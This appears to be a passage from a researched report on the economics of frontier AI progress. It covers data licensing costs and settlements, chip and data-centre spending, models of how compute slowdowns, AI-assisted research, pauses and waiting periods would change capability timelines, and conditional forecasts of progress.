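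But the $3,000 settled a piracy claim and wasn't a licence fee. An earlier judge in the case, William Alsup, had ruled that training on books was fair use, which American law allows without permission, but that keeping millions of pirated copies was not. Anthropic paid to avoid a trial over the piracy, where damages could have reached hundreds of billions of dollars, according to The Indian Express' *US judge approves Anthropic’s $1.5 billion settlement of copyright lawsuit*. That risk raised the price, though the ruling on training limited it because authors could no longer demand money for the training itself. Authors who were free to refuse the use of their books for training might have asked for more or less than $3,000.

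Anthropic also had a cheaper lawful way to get books. It bought millions of printed copies, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages, and Alsup allowed this too. Suppose a copy costs $20 including the scanning. For a developer that spends $32 billion a year on training, as OpenAI planned to in 2026, the possible bills look like this, if a book contains about 100,000 tokens:

| What the developer pays for | Cost | Addition to $32 billion |
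|---|---|---|
| One printed copy of each of 7 million books | $0.14 billion | 0.4% |
| 482,000 books at $3,000 | About $1.5 billion | 5% |
| 7 million books at $3,000 | $21 billion | 66% |
| 15 trillion tokens, written afresh at $2 an hour | About $22 billion | 70% |
| 15 trillion tokens at the settlement's price per token | $450 billion | 1,400% |

(Seven million is roughly the number of pirated books in Anthropic's library, though many of them did not qualify for the settlement.)

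Developers could afford the settlement's price for a few hundred thousand books, but not for the whole web. Although $3,000 is small for a book that took a year to write, it works out at three cents a token, and most web pages took far less effort. By adding 10 per cent to its training budget, the developer could pay about $21 for every 100,000 tokens. That would delay progress by about three weeks if compute grows fivefold a year, though whether the fee would be fair is harder to judge than whether developers could afford it.

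Developers could afford much less when they started. GPT-3's final training run cost around $5 million, which would have paid for fewer than 1,700 books at the settlement's rate. If OpenAI had had to pay that rate in 2020, it would have had to leave out most books. Free text may therefore have let a small company try scaling earlier than it otherwise could, though a company as rich as Google could have paid.

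### Models trained only on text that people had released

Writers have a stronger bargaining position when they can refuse the use of their work than when they can only charge for it. About 350 authors opted out of the Anthropic settlement, some hoping to win more in court, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge approves Anthropic’s $1.5-billion settlement with authors* (2026). However, *The German Commons* (2025), which describes a collection of 154 billion tokens of openly licensed German text, calls getting consent from the original authors infeasible at web scale.

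Developers can instead use text that the owners have already released. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025), in *The Common Pile v0.1*, collected eight terabytes of it from 30 sources, including research papers, government documents, old books, Wikipedia and computer code. They included only works that were out of copyright or whose licence let anyone use, change and share them for any purpose. They then trained two models called Comma, with 7 billion parameters each, one on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion. The table compares their average scores on 11 tests with those of models the same size, trained on the same number of tokens without such restrictions:

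| Tokens | Comma's score | Unrestricted models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 54.7 | Llama 53.4, MPT 54.3, OpenLLaMA 54.5 |
| 2 trillion | 57.4 | OLMo Twin 51.6, Llama 2 55.8, DeepSeek LLM 58.8 |

Comma did well on academic questions and programming. It did worse on a test of everyday common sense, where the 1-trillion-token model scored 62.6 against Llama's 76.2. Models learn to do well on that test largely from personal blogs, tutorials and writing about hobbies and sport, which are scarce in the Common Pile.

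The comparison is somewhat biased in Comma's favour, since the other models came out in 2023 and early 2024 and Comma's developers could use later methods. A fairer test in the same paper compared small models that were identical except for their training text. The model trained on the Common Pile scored an average of 40.8, compared with 43.7 for the one trained on FineWeb, a carefully filtered collection of ordinary web pages. Restricting the text therefore lowered performance, but only modestly at that size.

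*Open-sci-ref-0.02* (2025) repeated this comparison with more collections. Comma's data again fell short of the best unrestricted sets, but another permissively licensed collection, MixtureVitae, came close to a strong version of FineWeb on average. Nearly all of its catching up came from two tests that reward training on text resembling questions and instructions. On the other nine, it trailed by 0.59 to 0.64. The paper concludes that a collection's licence doesn't by itself predict how well a model trained on it will do.

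Nobody has shown that training only on openly licensed text works for frontier models, and the main obstacle is the shortage of such text. After filtering, the Common Pile holds about 460 billion tokens, so Kandpal and colleagues had to repeat parts of it up to 16 times to train Comma on 2 trillion. Alibaba trained Qwen3 8B, which is only slightly larger than Comma, on 36 trillion tokens, and it scored 71.3 on the same tests as the smaller Comma run. Alibaba's much larger budget explains some of the gap, but buying more chips would not give Comma's developers more text.

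How much text remains also depends on what counts as permission. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026) explains that European copyright law lets developers mine public text unless the owner has objected in a machine-readable form. Apertus's developers honoured such objections and still had 15 trillion tokens, over 30 times as many as in the filtered Common Pile. A right to opt out therefore removes little text at present, while requiring permission in advance removes most of it. More owners would probably opt out if they expected developers to pay them to opt back in.

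Even an open licence is not quite consent to training, because many writers chose one before anybody had heard of language models. The Dutch team behind GPT-NL leaves out text whose licence requires derived works to carry the same licence, because it assumes a trained model may count as a derived work. The Common Pile includes such text. Comma's developers did not pay the writers of openly licensed text either, so while Comma is evidence that developers can train a model without taking text against its owners' terms, it is not evidence that they can train one without unpaid text.

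Synthetic text, which is text generated by models, could relieve the shortage, and DeepSeek relied on it to fine-tune R1. But a model trained on unlicensed books passes on some of what it learned in the text it generates. Kandpal and colleagues left out synthetic text because nobody has settled whether its maker may license it freely. Reinforcement learning on mathematics and code avoids some of this difficulty but must still start from a model trained on a great deal of human text.

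A compulsory licence would avoid the difficulty of asking everyone for permission. Writers would be paid but could no longer refuse. Radio stations in many countries pay a collecting society for the right to play almost any song, and the society divides the money among musicians. A 10 per cent levy on Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 would have raised $1.6 billion, more than the whole book settlement.

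### Whether public text is free to learn from

Some people think nobody took anything unfairly. They argue that a novelist who has read a thousand novels owes their authors nothing beyond the price of the copies, and that copyright doesn't cover facts or general style. Alsup reasoned similarly when he called the training of Claude "exceedingly transformative". On this view, the exploitation claim fails for any text that a developer obtained lawfully, however little it paid. Alsup's ruling isn't a binding national precedent, as Thubron notes in *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval*, and music publishers are suing Anthropic for $3 billion over songs and other works.

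Comparing AI training to a person reading works well for one book but less well for all of them, because no novelist can read everything and then write to order for millions of customers at once. Katya complained that ChatGPT had taken her work and that Mercor then invited her to train a model to do it. A licence fee for her old articles would not have replaced her job, so the harm she describes needs a different remedy, such as unemployment insurance or a share of the income from AI. Someone can think that learning from public text is fair and also that the people it puts out of work deserve help.

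The dispute over price is hard to settle because texts are worth far more together than individually. Suppose a million books add $10 billion to the value of a model, an average of $10,000 each. Removing any one of them might lower the value by only a dollar, since the others contain most of the same information. A developer that bargained with each author separately would pay at most about a dollar a book. If all the authors bargained together and could withhold everything, they could demand up to $10,000 a book. A developer might willingly pay either price, and the cost of training a model doesn't determine which is fair.

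That gap is the best argument for treating the training text as a common contribution, which is roughly how Guastella and Senator Sanders justify public ownership. If nobody can work out what each writer is owed, a public shareholding can at least return some of the money to people in general, without anyone having to trace billions of pages to their authors. But the argument doesn't establish how large the public's share should be. Chips, electricity and researchers contributed too, and Sanders's 50 per cent isn't based on any estimate of what the text was worth.

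It is also unclear which public has the claim. People in almost every country wrote the text, but the dividend from Sanders's fund would go to Americans, and the Kenyan workers who filtered the text for OpenAI would get nothing from it.

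## What forecasts of continued progress assume

Paying data workers and writers properly would take some money out of a developer's budget, though probably not enough to stop the budget growing. Most forecasts of AI depend on that growth, explicitly or not. They extend trends from years when the leading developers had the money to use four or five times as much training compute each year as the year before.

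### Spending on chips and data centres

In May 2026 Epoch AI put worldwide capital spending on AI chips and data centres at close to $1 trillion a year. That is almost 1 per cent of world output, and more than the $725 billion a year that Morgan Stanley's forecast implied. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta do much of the spending. Fortune reported that they planned capital spending of up to $740 billion between them for 2026, though this includes some non-AI spending, such as on Amazon's warehouses.

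The hyperscalers have been increasing their capital spending by about 70 per cent a year, and it now takes up most of their operating profits. They can't keep increasing it at that rate for long without borrowing, unless their profits grow as fast.

Customers pay a growing share of the bill. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) calculates that the revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualised revenue of $100 billion, about a tenth of the capital spending. The comparison is rough, because a data centre earns money for years and many of the new ones serve other businesses, but the builders are clearly counting on revenue they don't yet have.

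Growth in the computing power of AI chips sold has already slowed, from about sixfold in 2023 to 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to an October 2026 estimate by Epoch AI. The slowdown looks sharp because it is measured from 2023, when ChatGPT set off a rush for chips and Nvidia's AI sales more than quadrupled. The later rate is close to the growth expected when spending rises 70 per cent a year and each dollar buys about 30 per cent more computing than the year before (1.7 × 1.3 ≈ 2.2).

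### Using up the rest of the world's chips

OpenAI and Anthropic have grown faster than this by taking a larger share of the world's chips, which they can't do forever. If their compute grows g-fold a year and the world's grows w-fold, then

share after t years = starting share × (g ÷ w)ᵗ.

In Epoch AI's illustration, g is 4 and w is 3. The last column of the table repeats the calculation with w at 2.5, the recent rate for chip sales:

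| Year | Share if world compute triples yearly | Share if it grows 2.5-fold yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 27% | 32% |
| 2 | 36% | 51% |
| 3 | 47% | 82% |
| 4 | 63% | No chips left |
| 5 | 84% | No chips left |

The real share would level off sooner, because Google and Meta own a third of the world's AI compute and are using it to build rival models. If Google, Meta and xAI also want fourfold growth, the five developers together start with roughly 40 per cent of the world's compute and would need the entire supply in about three years if it grows at the faster rate, or two at the slower one.

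After that, the leaders' compute can grow only as fast as the supply of chips. For it to keep quadrupling every year, the whole industry's output would have to quadruple every year too. Since chips deliver about 30 per cent more compute per dollar each year, spending would have to roughly triple annually. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $3.1 trillion in 2028, $9.5 trillion in 2029 and $29 trillion in 2030, about a quarter of current annual world output. Epoch AI thinks such growth would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up the economy dramatically.

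OpenAI seems to expect its data centres to grow somewhat more slowly. Their power capacity tripled in 2024 and again in 2025, to 1.9 gigawatts, and the company forecasts a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts for 2027. If that means 12, capacity would grow about 2.5-fold a year from 2025 to 2027.

None of this would stop progress, because old chips keep working while companies add new ones. Suppose the world's compute has just tripled in a year, so that two thirds of it is new, and spending then stays flat. If chips improve 30 per cent a year, total compute would grow by 87 per cent in the first year, 60 per cent in the second and 49 per cent in the third, ignoring chips that break or are retired. Even a company whose compute didn't grow could keep doing research and training new models with the chips it had.

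### How long a slowdown would delay capabilities

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates when AI models would reach certain levels of capability if growth in compute slowed. It measures capability by time horizon, a metric METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model has a time horizon of one hour if it succeeds half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person an hour. From 2019 to 2025, the best models' time horizon doubled about every seven months.

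The model has three steps:

1. The time horizon, Y, depends on effective compute, C × A, where C is training compute and A is the gain from better methods.
2. Researchers find better methods by running experiments, so A grows in proportion to the growth of experimental compute. The ratio is λ ÷ β, where λ measures how much extra experiments help and β how quickly good ideas get harder to find.
3. If training and experimental compute grow together, then

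growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ ÷ β) × growth of compute,

where γ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1 per cent.

Whitfill and colleagues put γ at about 0.45 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ ÷ β at OpenAI. On those figures, ten times the compute makes the time horizon 2.8 times as long if methods stay the same, and about 7.7 times as long if developers also use the extra compute to find better methods. A slowdown in buying chips would therefore reduce progress a great deal, because a developer would lose both the larger model and the discoveries it would have made with those chips.

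In the model, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon. (Growth rates here are logarithmic, so half of fourfold growth is twofold growth.) Whitfill and colleagues applied OpenAI's 2025 projection of its spending, under which compute keeps growing at about the usual rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. An AI system that can do a month-long task 50 per cent of the time would then arrive in 2033, rather than in 2029, as the simple trend predicts. One that can do it 80 per cent of the time would arrive seven years later than on the trend.

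A slowdown delays harder milestones more because more of the progress toward them happens at the slower rate. If growth continues at its normal rate for three years and then the rate halves, a milestone that was four years away on the old trend arrives after five years, and one that was six years away arrives after nine.

The evidence for the model is thin. Whitfill and colleagues checked it against two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the developer had varied the compute but kept the methods much the same. The time horizon rose with compute in nearly a straight line on logarithmic scales, with some flattening among the largest models. If that flattening is real, delays get longer, and in a version of the forecast that includes it, the delay to week-long tasks grows from two years to seven.

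The paper's calendar dates are also out of date, because AI has improved faster since 2025 than its long-run trend. The delays depend on a projection that OpenAI may have revised several times, and Whitfill and colleagues call the scenario mainly illustrative. Their more durable result is that forecasters can't count on better methods to make up for a fall in investment, because the same investment pays for the experiments needed to develop those methods.

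Whitfill and colleagues state that this result assumes research is short of computing and that extra researchers, human or artificial, can't make up for it. When they added human researchers to the model, halving compute growth still slowed growth in the time horizon by about 45 per cent. But they assumed that OpenAI's staff grew 1.6-fold a year. If AI assistants made the effective workforce grow tenfold a year while compute grew fourfold, the same formula would give a slowdown of only about 28 per cent. Forecasts of progress after a fall in investment therefore depend mainly on how far assistants can replace experiments.

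### AI that speeds up AI research

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* predicted that AI would do a substantial part of AI research once models could handle tasks lasting tens of hours. It also predicted that limits on compute would somewhat slow the growth in the length of tasks models can handle, and that automated research would speed it up.

The best evidence on the second effect is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimates that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before, based on their scores on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Overall, METR wouldn't be surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

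The 1.9 figure could be too high. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and models may improve faster on these than on ordinary work. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, as Infobae reports. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. In informal polls, staff said the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people answered quickly and one person's faster work needn't speed up the whole company.

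Outsiders can see only part of the improvement. Anthropic had reported an acceleration of 1.7 times with its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi notes that one could argue from the public models alone that progress jumped once and then returned to its old rate, but that the internal models rule this out. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.) Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

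METR guesses that AI caused 80 per cent of the acceleration. Taken literally, this means that AI assistance accounted for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and that without it Anthropic would have been improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before, rather than 1.9 times. People still ran the research and used the models mainly as assistants.

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, which counts against the simplest version of the argument from investment, in which more chips lead to more progress. But we can't tell from the assessment how useful the assistants would have been if Anthropic's compute had stopped growing. METR saw no sign that a shortage of compute, data or ideas would block progress in the following 12 months, but it wasn't confident and had changed its mind about these limits several times during the work.

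The finding matters for the firm claim because Anthropic's most useful assistants were unavailable outside the company. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October 2026. Suppose a leader starts four months ahead and advances at 1.9 times the old pace, while its closest rival advances at 1.4 times. After a year, the lead has grown from four months of progress at the old pace to ten, which the rival would need about seven months to cover. If the leader shut down at that point, the frontier would lose much more than it would have in 2025.

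Anthropic evidently believes it knows things its rivals don't. It said it cut METR's evidence from the public report to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing exactly what drove the speed-up would risk giving others a roadmap, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He also called the material commercially sensitive, and a company may keep such material secret even if its competitors already know it.

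The leading developers have stayed close together so far. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 30 November that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and mid-November, and one of its managers had said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. OpenAI is working on an AI researcher. If AI speeds up research by a similar amount at every leading developer, progress accelerates without depending more on any one of them. It would still depend more on the leaders as a group, since a new public laboratory or a university would have to start with whatever models they chose to sell.

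### What the interruptions interrupted

Governments and companies have interrupted AI development several times, which gives some evidence about what progress can do without.

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, interrupting Chinese developers' legal supply of the best hardware. They could still buy weaker chips, rent computing abroad and get some smuggled chips, and they kept making progress. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts them six to seven months behind American developers, but estimates that the lag would be 13 to 14 months if they benefited less from following. They can distill American models, copy proven methods and buy similar training tasks more cheaply.

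Nobody knows how far behind China would be with free access to chips, so the size of the export controls' effect is uncertain. We can also learn little from the controls about a worldwide shortage, because American developers kept buying chips, including those China didn't get, and Chinese developers could still follow their lead.

The US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic, an American company, to withdraw its two most advanced models on 12 June 2026, and customers had no access to them until 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Development evidently continued, since Anthropic finished training one of its unreleased models in July. Its annualised revenue rose from nearly $45 billion in May to around $65 billion in September. The company was growing so fast that losing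 sales for 19 days did it no visible harm, but a year-long ban would have, because sales help pay for compute.

Anthropic had planned to begin pretraining its next model in November 2026. Amodei announced that month that the company would wait until January, at least six weeks later than planned, and work on security and alignment first. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from text. The company continued its smaller-scale research, and it had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better.

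Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* questions how significant the delay is, since no outsider saw the original schedule and Anthropic alone decides when the pause ends. However, Anthropic had already told investors in its October share prospectus that it had delayed pretraining by more than a month. A false statement there could get the company into legal trouble, so the delay was probably real.

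The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the six-week delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, less than a tenth of the delay. That is plausible for a single delay, because one company's pretraining is only part of its work and its rivals didn't wait. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, welcomes Amodei's plan as a step in the right direction but argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China.

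A waiting period that applies to every new model adds up to a longer delay. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on making later models more capable, and Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) adds such waits to the AI Futures Project's model of how AI speeds up its own development. It estimates that a 14-day wait would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people, by 37 days, and that a 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days. The effect is modest because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both this estimate and the figure of two to three days come from the AI Futures Project's modelling, so they are not independent evidence.

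The world's total investment in AI kept growing through all these interruptions. They are fairly good evidence that progress can continue when one company pauses or loses sales, or when one country buys fewer chips. They are almost no evidence of what would happen in a year when everyone bought fewer chips.

### How well trend lines have predicted AI

Forecasters who expected AI progress to slow down have a poor recent record. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions, including his own, against 18 months of results. The general public and superforecasters, who have a strong record of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did somewhat better. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and Todd's rule of thumb is that what they expected in six months took six to 18 months.

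| What people predicted | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test (Todd) | 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test (Todd) | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of software task done with 80% success (most forecasters) | 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $90 billion a year by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
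| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | About 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd had tried to follow the trend, but his forecasts were still too low. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old rate and the new one. He also misjudged how percentage scores rise. Under steady progress, a rise from 2 to 4 per cent is the same size of step as a rise from 10 to 20, but he had expected something closer to 10 to 12. He corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and says his forecasts were more accurate afterwards.

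Shorter-range forecasts did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared survey forecasts made one year ahead with the 2025 results and found the median forecast close on most tests. On FrontierMath, the median forecast was 40 per cent and the best model scored 40.7. The clearest miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where the forecast was 20 points too low. Forecasters who missed badly tended to expect too little progress.

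This is a good reason to distrust predictions that AI is about to stall when they give no reason, but it is weaker evidence that today's trend will continue to 2030. Investment rose steeply in every year that Todd scored, and forecasters who had assumed it would keep rising got credit for that assumption. Spaceflight forecasts made in the mid-1960s would also have scored well until the American government cut NASA's budget.

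Todd thinks revenue is the one item he may have been too optimistic about. He predicted that the frontier companies would earn $225 billion a year by the end of 2026. A revenue shortfall would matter more to a long forecast than a lower test score than predicted, because revenue pays for the compute needed to achieve later scores.

### Forecasts that state their conditions

A conditional forecast is a prediction that includes the conditions it depends on, such as a rate of investment. It is more useful here than a single date because writers who expect AI to stall and writers who expect rapid progress often make different assumptions about funding.

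Suppose private investment collapsed and spending on new chips fell by 80 per cent, just after a year in which the world's compute had tripled. If the new chips were 30 per cent better, total compute would still grow by about 17 per cent in the following year. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, a time horizon that had doubled every seven months would then double about every four years. That figure assumes that compute alone sets the pace, so it is not a prediction. Progress would probably be faster for a while, because the surviving developers could rent idle chips cheaply and would still have their AI assistants. But they would also need money to run the chips, and some of today's developers pay their bills with investors' money.

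Unlike a closure, a state takeover that kept a developer running would give the government the unreleased models as well as the chips, so its researchers could keep using those models as assistants. This difference has become more important. The government might still lose many of the researchers. It is harder to say whether a new public laboratory could do equally well, because it would start without those models.

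If all American developers stopped, Chinese developers could probably match the most advanced American models in six or seven months, because they could still learn from them. After that, they would have no better models to learn from and too few chips, so their progress would slow. A halt that included China would last as long as both governments enforced it. In the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*, superintelligence arrives in 2030 by default and in 2040 if the American and Chinese governments act together. The scenario is a recommendation, so the ten-year delay is a goal, and Amodei considers stopping AI development infeasible.

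| Condition | Likely effect on frontier progress | Basis | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One leading developer closes | A delay of weeks to several months | Rivals released almost equal models within eight weeks in early 2026; a six-week training delay at Anthropic had a modelled effect of days | Fairly high for 2026, but lower if private research assistants let one company pull ahead |
| Private investment collapses and nobody replaces it | A sharp slowdown within a year or two, while people go on using existing models | Whitfill and colleagues' model; earlier slumps in AI funding | High that progress slows, low on how much |
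| A state takes over the leading developers and spends as much | Some disruption at first, then perhaps a similar pace if staff and suppliers stay | Berg and Ho's estimate of what public money could buy; the founding of TSMC | Low, because no public laboratory has had a frontier budget |
| Developers must pay for training data | About three weeks' delay if fees add 10 per cent to training budgets; much longer if every owner must agree in advance | The cost of the Anthropic book settlement; the small supply of openly licensed text | Moderate for fees, low for advance consent |
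| All major developers stop, including those in China | Almost no progress at the frontier until somebody breaks the agreement or replaces them | The cost of frontier training; ChinaTalk's estimate of how much followers rely on leaders | High while the halt holds, low on how long it would hold |
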